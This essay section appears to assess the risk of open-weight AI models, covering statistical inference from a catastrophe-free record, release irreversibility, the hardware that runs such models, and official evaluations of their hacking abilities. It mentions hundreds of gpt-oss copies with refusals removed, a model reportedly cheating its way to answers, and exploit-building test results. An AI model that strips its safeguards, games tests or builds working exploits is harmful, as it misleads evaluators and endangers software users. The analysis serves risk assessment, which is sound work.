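Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) announced the first LLaMA model on February 24, 2023, about 3.8 years before December 2026. Dividing 3 by 3.8 gives an upper bound of about 0.8 catastrophes a year, so the record cannot exclude a rate of four every five years. *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) reported the release of K3's weights in July, a little over four months ago, so the bound for K3 alone is about 8 a year. Four months without a catastrophe can't rule out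 that rate, though hardly anyone believes the true rate is close to it. The calculation also overstates what the record can show, because nobody could yet have used K3 for an attack that takes six months to prepare.

The upper bound for the next equal period of exposure is 3 catastrophes whether we measure exposure in years, users or downloads. Defenders might prefer to count downloads, on the grounds that years understate how much people have used these models. Lambert and Brand counted 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026. If every download carries the same small risk, the upper bound is one catastrophe per 680 million downloads, or 3 over the next 2.04 billion. In general, after an exposure of *E* without a catastrophe, the bound is 3/*E* per unit, which gives 3 over another *E*.

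Counting downloads instead of years can even make the near future look worse. Total downloads had grown sixfold in a year, so about 1.7 billion of them came in that year. If people kept downloading at that pace, the upper bound for the following year would be 2.5 catastrophes, compared with 0.8 when we count years.

The rule also assumes that people would notice a catastrophe and connect it with the model. When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If investigators would find an open-weight model's part in a catastrophe only half the time, the bound of 0.8 a year doubles to 1.6.

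### Adding what people believed beforehand

Unlike the rule of three, Bayesian statistics takes into account what people had reason to believe before the record began, and it gives a more reassuring result from the same record. It starts with a prior, a range of possible rates weighted by how plausible each one seems, and adjusts the weights based on what has happened.

The gamma distribution is a convenient prior here. With a shape *a* and a rate *b*, its average is *a*/*b*, which falls to *a*/(*b* + *T*) after *T* years without a catastrophe. If the shape is 1 and the rate is 10, the prior average is 0.1 catastrophes per year, or one a decade. After 3.8 years without a catastrophe, the average falls to 1/13.8, or about 0.07. The chance of at least one catastrophe in the coming year falls from about 9% to 7%. The 95% upper bound is 0.22 catastrophes per year, compared with 0.8 from the record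 alone.

Much of this improvement comes from the prior. Setting *b* to 10 has the same effect as adding ten clean years to the record before it starts. People with different priors will therefore draw different conclusions, as this table shows for three priors with a shape of 1:

| Expected catastrophes a year beforehand | After 3.8 clean years | After K3's four months alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
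| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.097 |
| 0.01 | 0.0096 | 0.00996 |

After a record without a catastrophe, someone who expected one every year should cut that estimate by about four-fifths, while someone who expected one a century should cut it by only 4%. The record is therefore strong evidence against the view that frequent disasters were imminent, but it gives little reason to worry less about a rare and very large one.

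Supporters of a capability threshold mostly have the second fear. For example, Greenblatt's estimate for models that can help amateurs make bioweapons rests on an added chance of a major pandemic somewhat above 0.1% a year. If people had been using such models since February 2023 and the added chance were exactly 0.1% a year, a clean record would still have been 99.6% likely. The rule-of-three bound would take about 3,000 clean years to fall to 0.1% a year.

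Engineers encountered this problem long before language models. Regulators wanted critical systems on airliners to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours, and nobody can test software for that long. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate should, after any period without a failure, give the software an even chance of running that long again without one. An observer who knew equally little about open-weight models should expect a catastrophe by September 2030 with even odds. Few people are that ignorant about AI, but the example shows how little a clean record can prove about future safety without other knowledge.

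Littlewood and Strigini also found that an observer who tests software for 1,000 hours, and wants to conclude that it will typically run for a million hours without failing, has to believe this almost from the start. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they thought the basic message still held. They suggested that society could either keep systems that need this level of reliability out of use or accept a lower standard of proof, as a political decision about acceptable risk. A government could likewise accept a lower standard of proof and permit open-weight models, without claiming that their record had shown them to be safe.

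### Whether the next model is like the last

Both calculations treat the years since 2023 as repeated experience of the same thing. Philosophers have long recognised that any inference from past to future needs an assumption of this kind. In David Hume's version, cases we haven't experienced must resemble those we have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* calls this the resemblance principle. For open-weight models, it means that future models must resemble earlier ones in what they would enable an attacker to do.

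Bertrand Russell's *On Induction* (1912) gives the classic example of the assumption failing. A man feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Under the assumption, each meal gives the chicken more reason to expect the next, so it should be most confident of being fed on the day it dies.

Russell thought repetition makes an outcome more probable, though never certain. In his example, someone who has seen only white swans may reasonably expect the next one to be white. But a person who knows that colour varies a lot within many species should be less confident, because an inference about colour is "peculiarly liable to error". Ability varies a lot between AI models, and developers spend billions of dollars to increase it, so an inference about what the next model can't do is liable to error for the same reason.

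How much the lack of a catastrophe so far tells us about future open-weight models depends on the reason for it. The models may have been too weak to help an attacker, in which case the record loses its value as they improve. Or perhaps very few people want to kill thousands of others, or defences such as the screening of DNA orders have stopped those who do. Either of these would also protect people from stronger models, at least until a model could help an attacker get around the defences.

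For most of the period, the models' weakness is enough to explain the absence of a catastrophe, as OpenAI's April 2025 assessment of its own models suggests. If the models couldn't have helped anyone cause a catastrophe, the years without one provide almost no evidence about how many people want to cause one or how well the defences work, because the record would have been the same either way.

Safety engineers require past and future use to be closely alike. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that failure-free hours count only if the software stayed exactly the same, with no updates, and was used under the same conditions as it will be in future. For a new product, Littlewood and Strigini would accept evidence from older products only if those products were highly similar, and they add that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

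Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula that treats each product as one trial. After *n* successes in *n* trials, and with no prior knowledge, the chance that the next trial will succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If we count 20 generations of open-weight models as harmless, the chance that the next will be harmless is 21/22, which leaves a risk of about 4.5%. Littlewood and Strigini consider the formula's assumptions optimistic, because a new product probably differs from its predecessors.

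A record without catastrophe is most reliable as a guide to future risk when the model and the kind of hardware stay the same. If people have run a small model on laptops for two years without disaster, another year of the same use is unlikely to produce one. The record also includes some models without safeguards. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed have appeared since its release. But the record can become outdated even if the model does not change, because better software tools may let people do more with the same weights.

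Much of older models' record can also apply to a new model that performs about as well as they do on tests of dangerous abilities. If the new model can do something dangerous that none of them could, their record still applies to its other uses, but hardly at all to that ability.

When old data only partly resemble the present case, statisticians sometimes give them less weight. With the prior of 0.1 a year, counting the 3.8 years in full lowers the estimate to 0.07. Counting them at half weight lowers it to 0.084, and at a tenth, to 0.096. At a tenth, almost four years of older models lower the estimate by about as much as K3's own four months. The choice of weight is a matter of judgement, though tests can inform it. How much the models' ability has changed therefore matters more than the length of the record.

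### Warnings that did not come true

Defenders can reply that people have been making this argument about the next model since at least 2019. In February of that year, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, but OpenAI withheld the full version. It warned that people could use such systems to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. The digital rights group EFF criticized the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up. In November, OpenAI released the full model, having found "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

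LLaMA caused similar alarm after its weights leaked. In June 2023, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about possible spam, fraud, malware and harassment. They pointed out that LLaMA would write a note from a fictitious son begging for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. But the only uses of LLaMA they could cite were automated conversations on the dating app Tinder and a short-lived Stanford chatbot that gave wrong and troubling answers.

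After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Dario Amodei said DeepSeek's model had done worse than almost any other in Anthropic's safety tests. Transformer's *How to think about DeepSeek* quotes his explanation that the model had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against giving out hard-to-find information about bioweapons. No biological attack is known to have followed the release.

These episodes should make us trust the forecasters less, especially about timing. Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped found Anthropic, both helped write the GPT-2 announcement. In an essay quoted by Willison (2024), Clark looks back on the GPT-2 decision and admits to "a poor record" of predicting when such harms will arrive and on what scale. If governments had banned GPT-2 or LLaMA, they would have lost the benefits of those models and prevented little harm.

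However, none of these warnings was a prediction that the model in question would cause a catastrophe. OpenAI and the senators were mainly worried about fraud, spam and fake content, and criminals have very likely used later open-weight models for fraud. The senators also mentioned sexual deepfakes made with Stable Diffusion, a problem that has since become much worse. Amodei's remark about DeepSeek described a test result about missing safeguards. Some of the warnings were explicitly about later models. OpenAI wrote in August 2019 that the problems of large models would "grow, rather than diminish, over time". In *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?*, Adler (2025) took an advance in Anthropic's closed models as a sign that openly available models would soon be able to help with bioweapons.

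A false alarm should count more heavily against a forecaster the more confident the forecast was. Suppose one forecaster gave each of these three releases a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a sceptic gave each 0.1%. The chance of three harmless releases is 73% by the forecaster's estimate and 99.7% by the sceptic's. Someone who began by trusting the two equally should now favour the sceptic by only 58 to 42. If the forecaster had said 90%, three harmless releases would have discredited them. The people who made the warnings can fairly be criticised for not giving probabilities, because nobody can score the warnings properly without them.

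Defenders can also object that no evidence seems able to weaken the threshold argument. Whenever a model turns out to be harmless, the argument's supporters can say that it was below the threshold and that the next one may not be. Such an argument deserves suspicion, because people could use it to justify restricting any technology indefinitely.

Supporters of restriction can meet this objection by naming a measurable ability in advance, accepting that the record starts to count once an open-weight model has it, and not raising the threshold afterwards. The record would lower their estimate of the risk slowly, since halving a prior estimate of 0.1 catastrophes a year takes ten years without one. But they could also agree on other evidence that would change their minds, such as laboratory trials in which novices with the model do no better than novices without it.

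Counting smaller incidents would provide evidence sooner. Suppose there would be about ten failed or minor biological attacks for every catastrophic one. If investigators were sure there had been no AI-assisted attempts of any size in 3.8 years, the upper bound on catastrophes would fall from 0.8 to 0.08 a year. This is probably the most promising way for defenders to strengthen their case. But investigators would have to detect minor attempts reliably, and small attacks would have to be more common than large ones, which may not be true if a model mainly helps experts.

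### When a release cannot be undone

Even a small remaining chance of catastrophe can affect an irreversible decision such as releasing weights. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyses a similar choice about whether to develop a wild area. People who leave the area alone can still build on it if they learn that it had little value, but once they build, they can't restore it if they learn that it was precious. Waiting therefore has extra value, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

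A simple example shows how this applies to weights. Suppose the world would gain $10 billion from a model's release, and there is a 2% chance that the model is dangerous and would do $100 billion of damage. Testing it first delays the release and costs $1 billion in lost benefits. If the test shows the model to be dangerous, the developer withholds it and the world gains nothing. All these figures are invented:

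| Choice | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Release now | $8.0 billion |
| Test first, with a test that catches every dangerous model | $8.8 billion |
| Test first, with a test that catches half of them | $7.9 billion |
| Test first, with a test that catches none | $7.0 billion |

Releasing the model immediately looks worthwhile because the expected gain is positive, but running a good test first increases that gain. The increase comes entirely from what the test reveals. A test that catches only half the dangerous models isn't worth the delay here, and waiting without learning anything only reduces the expected gain.

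If the model were closed, the developer could withdraw it. Suppose the developer did so after the model had caused $5 billion of damage and before it had done any good. The expected gain from immediate release would then be $9.7 billion, more than for any choice in the table, so learning from experience would be better than testing first.

A clean record of similar models can justify skipping the test if it lowers the 2% chance of danger far enough. Immediate release is better than even a perfect test once that chance is below about 1.1%. The record since 2023 lowered the Bayesian estimate by about a quarter, which would bring 2% down to about 1.5%. Reaching 1.1% at the same rate would take about eight clean years, all with models much like the new one.

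A higher cost of delay can reverse the result. If testing cost $2 billion in lost benefits instead of $1 billion, immediate release would be better than even a perfect test. The OECD notes that policy costs can be irreversible too, so option value doesn't always favour restriction. A hospital that gets a model six months late can't undo a break-in the model would have helped it prevent, and a start-up that runs out of money while it waits may never reopen.

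Delaying a model's release keeps the choice open only until someone else releases a comparable model. OpenAI acknowledged in February 2019 that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and hoped mainly to gain time for discussion. It used the next nine months to release larger versions in stages and study how people might misuse them. By the time it published the full model in November, other developers had released larger ones.

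## What runs on Apple silicon and high-end graphics cards

The record of harmless home use covers only models that fit on home computers. In late 2026, a top gaming card can run a model with 30 to 40 billion weights, and a single high-end Mac can run one several times larger. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, needs a group of linked Macs costing about $90,000. On standard tests, the best models for a single gaming card have matched the best closed models of six to twelve months earlier.

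### Memory and speed

The memory needed for a model's weights, in bytes, is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by 8. A model with 32 billion weights therefore needs 64 GB at 16 bits per weight and 16 GB at 4 bits.

The computer also needs working memory, mainly for a cache that stores the model's calculations on the text so far. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the cache grows with every token. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, allowed about 7 GB for a cache of 8,000 tokens and another 2 GB for software. Newer designs can need far less. The figures in Classmethod's *I tried running Meta's open-weight Muse Glimmer 30B on DGX Spark* imply about 17 kilobytes per token for Muse-Glimmer-30B, the small model Meta released in August, so 8,000 tokens would take less than 0.2 GB.

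Speed depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the computer can read from memory each second. The computer has to read through the weights once to write each token, so its top speed is its bandwidth divided by the size of the weights. With 16 GB of weights and a bandwidth of 1,600 GB per second, it can write at most 100 tokens per second. Bandwidth matters less while the computer reads the user's question, because it processes many tokens in each pass through the weights. AllThings.How explains that computing power is the main limit at that stage.

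Software can get around the limit on writing speed. In speculative decoding, a small helper model guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. A computer can also process many requests at once. LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card ran Meta's model at 236 tokens per second for one user with speculative decoding, and at up to 1,452 in total across simultaneous requests. At the higher rate, one card could write about 400,000 phishing emails of 300 tokens each in a day, so home hardware does not really limit the volume of fraud.

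### Fitting a larger model into memory

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, which reduces the memory a model needs but also lowers its quality somewhat. At 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values. To limit the loss in quality, the software divides the weights into small groups and gives each group its own scale. According to Mac Playbook's *MLX Quantization*, an unsigned guide for Mac users, 4-bit quantization raises perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 1 to 3%. The loss could matter more in long tasks, where small errors add up.

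Real files are usually somewhat larger than the formula's estimate, because the scales take up space and developers often leave parts of a model unquantized. Classmethod lists two 4-bit versions of Muse-Glimmer-30B. One is 15.88 GB, close to the expected 15 GB, but the other is 25.42 GB because its makers quantized only part of the model.

Many larger models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which the model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. The computer still has to keep all the experts in memory, but it reads only the active ones. Epoch AI lists one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models as having 235 billion weights, of which 22 billion are active at a time. At 4 bits the whole model takes up about 118 GB, but the computer reads only 11 GB per token, so it can generate text about ten times as fast as with an ordinary model of the same size.

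This speed comes with a loss of quality. According to Epoch AI, a mixture-of-experts model performs worse than an ordinary model with the same total number of weights, but better than one with the same number of active weights. The design suits a computer with plenty of memory and moderate bandwidth, such as a high-end Mac.

### Why Macs hold more but run more slowly

A gaming card has its own memory, separate from the rest of the PC's. The RTX 5090 has 32 GB and can read it at about 1,790 GB per second. In a Mac with Apple silicon, the main processor and the graphics processor share one pool of unified memory, so a model can use most of the computer's memory. Apple (2026) sells its Mac Studio desktop with up to 128 GB on the M5 Max chip and up to 512 GB on the M5 Ultra, but both chips read memory more slowly than the RTX 5090.

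A shortage of memory chips has made all these machines more expensive. The cheapest RTX 5090 in Germany cost over €5,200 in September, about 2.5 times its list price, according to TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* reports that the cheapest air-cooled cards at an American retailer cost at least three times the list price, or about $6,000. Graphics card prices in general rose 35% in three months, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026).

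Macs have followed the same course. TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* reports a starting price of $22,299 for that version in November, compared with $9,499 for its predecessor in March 2025. The cheapest M5 Max version costs $2,499, according to Notebookcheck, but has only 36 GB. The last column below gives the highest speed, without speculative decoding, for an ordinary model with 32 billion weights at 4 bits:

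| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Price in late 2026 | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 (card only) | 32 GB | About 1,790 GB/s | About $6,000 | 112 tokens/s |
| Mac Studio, M5 Max | Up to 128 GB | Up to 614 GB/s | From $2,499 with 36 GB | 38 tokens/s |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | Up to 512 GB | Up to 1,200 GB/s | $10,799 with 256 GB, $22,299 with 512 GB | 75 tokens/s |

The card is faster for any model that fits on it. If a model doesn't fit, the software can keep the rest of the weights in the PC's main memory, which is much slower. Suppose a model is 70 GB and the main memory supplies 90 GB per second. The card holds 32 GB, and reading the other 38 GB from main memory takes about 0.4 seconds per token, so the PC writes only about two tokens per second. That is too slow for conversation but may be acceptable for jobs that can run overnight.

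### Three models and what they need

A model with 32 billion weights needs 16 GB at 4 bits per weight, so it fits on an RTX 5090 with plenty of room for the cache. Notebookcheck reports that Muse-Glimmer-30B, a current model of about this size, needs 24 GB of video memory, so the older RTX 4090 can run it too. Epoch AI put the RTX 5090's limit at about 40 billion weights.

A model with 70 billion weights takes up 70 GB at 8 bits per weight. It would need three RTX 5090s but fits on a single 128 GB Mac. Such a Mac might cost roughly $5,000, if Apple charges about the same for extra memory on the M5 Max as for the first upgrade on the M5 Ultra. The Mac could generate at most nine tokens per second, which is faster than most people read.

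Reasoning models, however, write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that their output could average 20,000 tokens, which would take this Mac about 38 minutes to generate, compared with three minutes for the smaller model on the gaming card. A home user therefore loses some of a large model's practical ability, because a task that needs hundreds of such answers would take days.

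The file Moonshot published for Kimi K3 is 1.56 TB, or about 4.5 bits for each of the model's 2.8 trillion weights. Holding it in memory would take 49 RTX 5090s, costing nearly $300,000. At exactly 4 bits, the weights would take up 1.4 TB and need 44 cards, so Moonshot has already made most of the saving that quantization offers. Quantizing to 2 bits would roughly halve the file, but Epoch AI warns that extreme quantization tends to reduce quality considerably.

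Macs are a much cheaper way to run K3. Three 512 GB Macs would leave almost no room for working memory, so in practice it takes four, which cost about $89,000 in total. Apple's software can link them over Thunderbolt and treat their memory as one pool. By Apple's own measurements, four linked Macs run a model up to three times as fast as one.

People already run models on linked Macs. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights and takes up about 493 GB at roughly 4 bits per weight. TechRadar reports that it doesn't fit on one 512 GB Mac once Apple's engineers allow for working memory. Meta's instructions call for two 512 GB Macs or four 256 GB Macs, and either set costs about $43,000 or more. An enthusiast could spend that much, but few people will.

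### How far home models are behind the frontier

Epoch AI measured this capability lag in 2025. Its researchers worked out the largest model that would fit on the best gaming card of the time, then found the best open-weight models within that limit. They drew one trend line through those models' scores and another through the scores of the best models of any kind, and measured how many months apart the lines were:

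| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combination of several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, questions on many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers | 12.4 months |

A 32-billion-weight model from LG scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%.

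The lag was longest where people judged the answers, which fits Epoch AI's warning that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. The lag in ordinary use may therefore be longer than most of these figures indicate. On LM Arena, however, home models were improving faster than frontier models, gaining 125 points a year compared with 80.

The study included only models that fit entirely on one card. Someone with a 256 GB Mac could run stronger open-weight models and would be less far behind. Most people's laptops have much less memory than either machine, so their owners would be further behind.

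Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, regardless of size, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Using an index that combines many tests, it measured how long before each day the best closed model had last scored no higher than that day's best open model. A similar estimate in October 2025 put the lag at three months. The newer Hugging Face survey found a lag of two to five months this autumn.

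The four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI counted an open model as caught up if it had at least a 5% chance of being the better model, given the uncertainty in the scores. Noisy scores therefore make the lag look shorter. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher, the lag rose to six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, higher than GPT-5 from August 2025 but lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025.

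Epoch AI also gives two reasons why even these estimates may be too short. First, open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, than on public ones, probably because their developers work harder to raise public scores, sometimes without making the model much more useful. Second, closed developers don't always release their best models, so the frontier may be further ahead than published scores show. The first reason matters more for misuse, because an attacker needs a model that works on unfamiliar problems.

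The same data allow a rough update for home computers. They include the hosted version of an Alibaba model with 35 billion weights, which would fit on one gaming card at 4 bits. It scored 144.9 in February 2026, while OpenAI's o3 scored 147.3 on its release in April 2025. By that comparison, the model was at least ten months behind, towards the upper end of the 2025 range. But this is only one model, and its score has a wide margin of error.

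### When today's strongest models could reach laptops

If the 2025 pattern continues, by late 2027 a single gaming card should be able to run a model that matches today's best on standard tests. Anthropic's Fable 5 was available by June 2026, so a model that matches it should run on such a card by about June 2027.

The blogger Saagar Pateder makes a similar forecast for cheaper machines in *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*. Mythos is Anthropic's most capable line of models. Pateder assumes that open-weight models are about four months behind on benchmarks, and asks when one as good as Fable 5 will fit on an ordinary MacBook Air. He expects performance on real work to catch up six to twelve months after benchmark scores do. An ordinary laptop has less memory than a top gaming card, which helps explain why his date is later than the one Epoch AI's figures imply.

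Pateder assumes that laptops don't improve, and considers this conservative. That would have been reasonable in most years, but in 2026 the same money bought much less memory. TechRadar calculates that Apple now charges about $37 per gigabyte to go from 96 GB to 512 GB on its top Mac, up from less than $10 a year earlier. If prices stay this high, fewer people will own machines that can run the better models, even if developers make those models smaller on schedule. People who bought their machines before prices rose will still benefit as the models improve.

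Both forecasts also assume that developers can keep fitting more ability into a small model, as they have so far. Epoch AI lists GPT-4, from 2023, at 1.8 trillion weights, a figure OpenAI hasn't confirmed, with a score of 31% on GPQA Diamond. In August 2025, a Tencent model with about 4 billion weights scored 61%. The smaller model is probably not better at everything, since such tests cover only some of what a large model knows. Nobody knows how much more ability a small model can hold, and this matters more for a 2029 forecast than for a 2027 one.

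### Private use, rented servers and thresholds

Most of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, which take up about 5 GB or less at 4 bits per weight and so fit on an ordinary laptop. Few people own $89,000 worth of Macs to run Kimi K3 on, so almost everyone who has used it must have done so on a company's servers. Its record of a few months therefore comes mostly from use that somebody could have monitored.

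An attacker can also rent a server by the hour from a cloud company and load downloaded weights onto it. The company will usually have a payment record and can close the account, but if it rents out only the machine, it may never see what the customer asks the model. The researchers at TeamT5 thought K3 cost too much for hackers to run. That is probably true of people working alone, but a government agency or a successful ransomware gang could easily afford the Macs or the rent.

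Hardware costs therefore hold back amateurs more than professionals. This weakens Scott Alexander's case for waiting, which relies on clumsy attackers providing a warning before competent ones succeed. If a large model becomes dangerous, well-funded groups could run it unmonitored straight away, while most amateurs would have to use a hosting company's service or wait for a smaller model. The first unmonitored attacks would then come from the most competent attackers.

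Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that any frontier AI capability is likely to be "widely available and unrestricted in less than a year", and that this complicates regulation. Opponents of restriction could argue that a capability threshold is therefore futile, because models on ordinary computers will soon reach any fixed level of ability.

But the lag figures come from a period when developers were free to publish weights. If every developer withheld models above a threshold, home users would have none of those models to download, however good their hardware was. If one capable developer kept publishing, the threshold would only delay the spread, for roughly as long as the lag figures suggest. The figures therefore support applying a threshold internationally as much as they support having none.

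Because the same abilities fit into smaller models over time, a government that exempted every model small enough for a home computer would, within a year or two, be exempting abilities it had earlier restricted. A rule based on measured ability avoids this problem, as long as regulators also test small models before their weights are public.

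## How close open-weight models are to dangerous capability

The largest open-weight models have probably passed the level of hacking ability at which OpenAI requires extra safeguards for its own models. In biology, they can answer many of the questions someone making a pathogen might ask, but a large trial in a real laboratory found that models from mid-2025 helped novices only a little, if at all. Models small enough for a gaming PC are weaker, and few tests of the current ones have been published.

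### Cyber tests in mid-2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, was its first public comparison of open-weight and closed models. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill such as finding flaws in software. The easiest 18 suited a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest 8 called for at least ten years of it. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

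GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, and its results were similar to theirs at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Through most of 2025, AISI had found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones.

AISI also ran both models on the simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so it performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a frontier model even when it came out.

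Open-weight models were further behind on a whole attack than on separate skills, as one would expect if small weaknesses at each step multiply. AISI treats the whole-attack result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately and also put it level with Opus 4.6. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. One of its tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The model has to build the most powerful exploit it can, meaning a program that takes advantage of the flaw, and it earns partial credit for reaching any of 16 milestones.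 The other test is a set of hacking puzzles:

| Model | ExploitBench | Hacking puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI uses item response theory, a method from exam scoring, to put models on a single scale. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − δ))). CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, so it can compare models that took partly different tests. On its scale, an extra 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to 91%. The method assumes that one ability explains every result, so a model's single score will be misleading if the model is good at puzzles but poor at long attacks.

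### Kimi K3

The two institutes tested Kimi K3 together and published the results on July 23, four days before Moonshot released the weights. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. TechInformed, a technology news site, points out that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. Reaching step 17 therefore probably means doing less than half the work.

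K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts. Only four closed models had done so before, and the best two succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten. With one success in ten, K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. K3 would still have crossed the lowest threshold proposed by Anterola and colleagues, which requires only one success, provided their computing budget allows attempts of this length.

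Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3's score came entirely from partial credit. The most serious outcome in the test is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 achieved it on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models achieved it on an average of 20.

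K3 was no use on these tasks to someone who needs a complete exploit, even though its score of 32% was almost half its rivals' scores. The score is still somewhat informative, because a model that reaches more of the early milestones may soon reach the last one.

### GLM-5.3

Two closed models from April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured. In its July study, AISI warned that its estimate of how far open-weight models lag couldn't be used to predict whether they would make the same jump. Within weeks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai delayed publishing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws.

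Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 against its own Mythos Preview, a model it had released only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. On a second test, which required taking full control of various open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had both scored zero.

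Vonk reports that Anthropic interprets the rise from zero as crossing a threshold. The second test alone is weak evidence for that. If Anthropic ran each task once, two equally good models would split four successes four to none about one time in eight. Anthropic also sells closed models and has an interest in how dangerous open ones appear.

But other testers have found much the same. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents, and the model completed three of them at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Closed models began to make this kind of progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

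The most convincing evidence comes from Epoch AI's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), which tested GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser. The model had up to 48 hours to attack each of six recent versions in an offline copy of the real environment. It started from flaws that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had fixed in its public code but not yet in the version on people's computers. It succeeded against all six, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each.

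The $1,000 excludes much of the cost. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including building the test environment, and a criminal would have to do some of the same preparation. They spent a similar amount on Chrome, and every attempt failed. They don't take these failures as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger model might succeed.

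### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking data from the model's training before publishing the weights. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company was unusually frank, for a product launch, about how it reduced the model's ability to write exploits.

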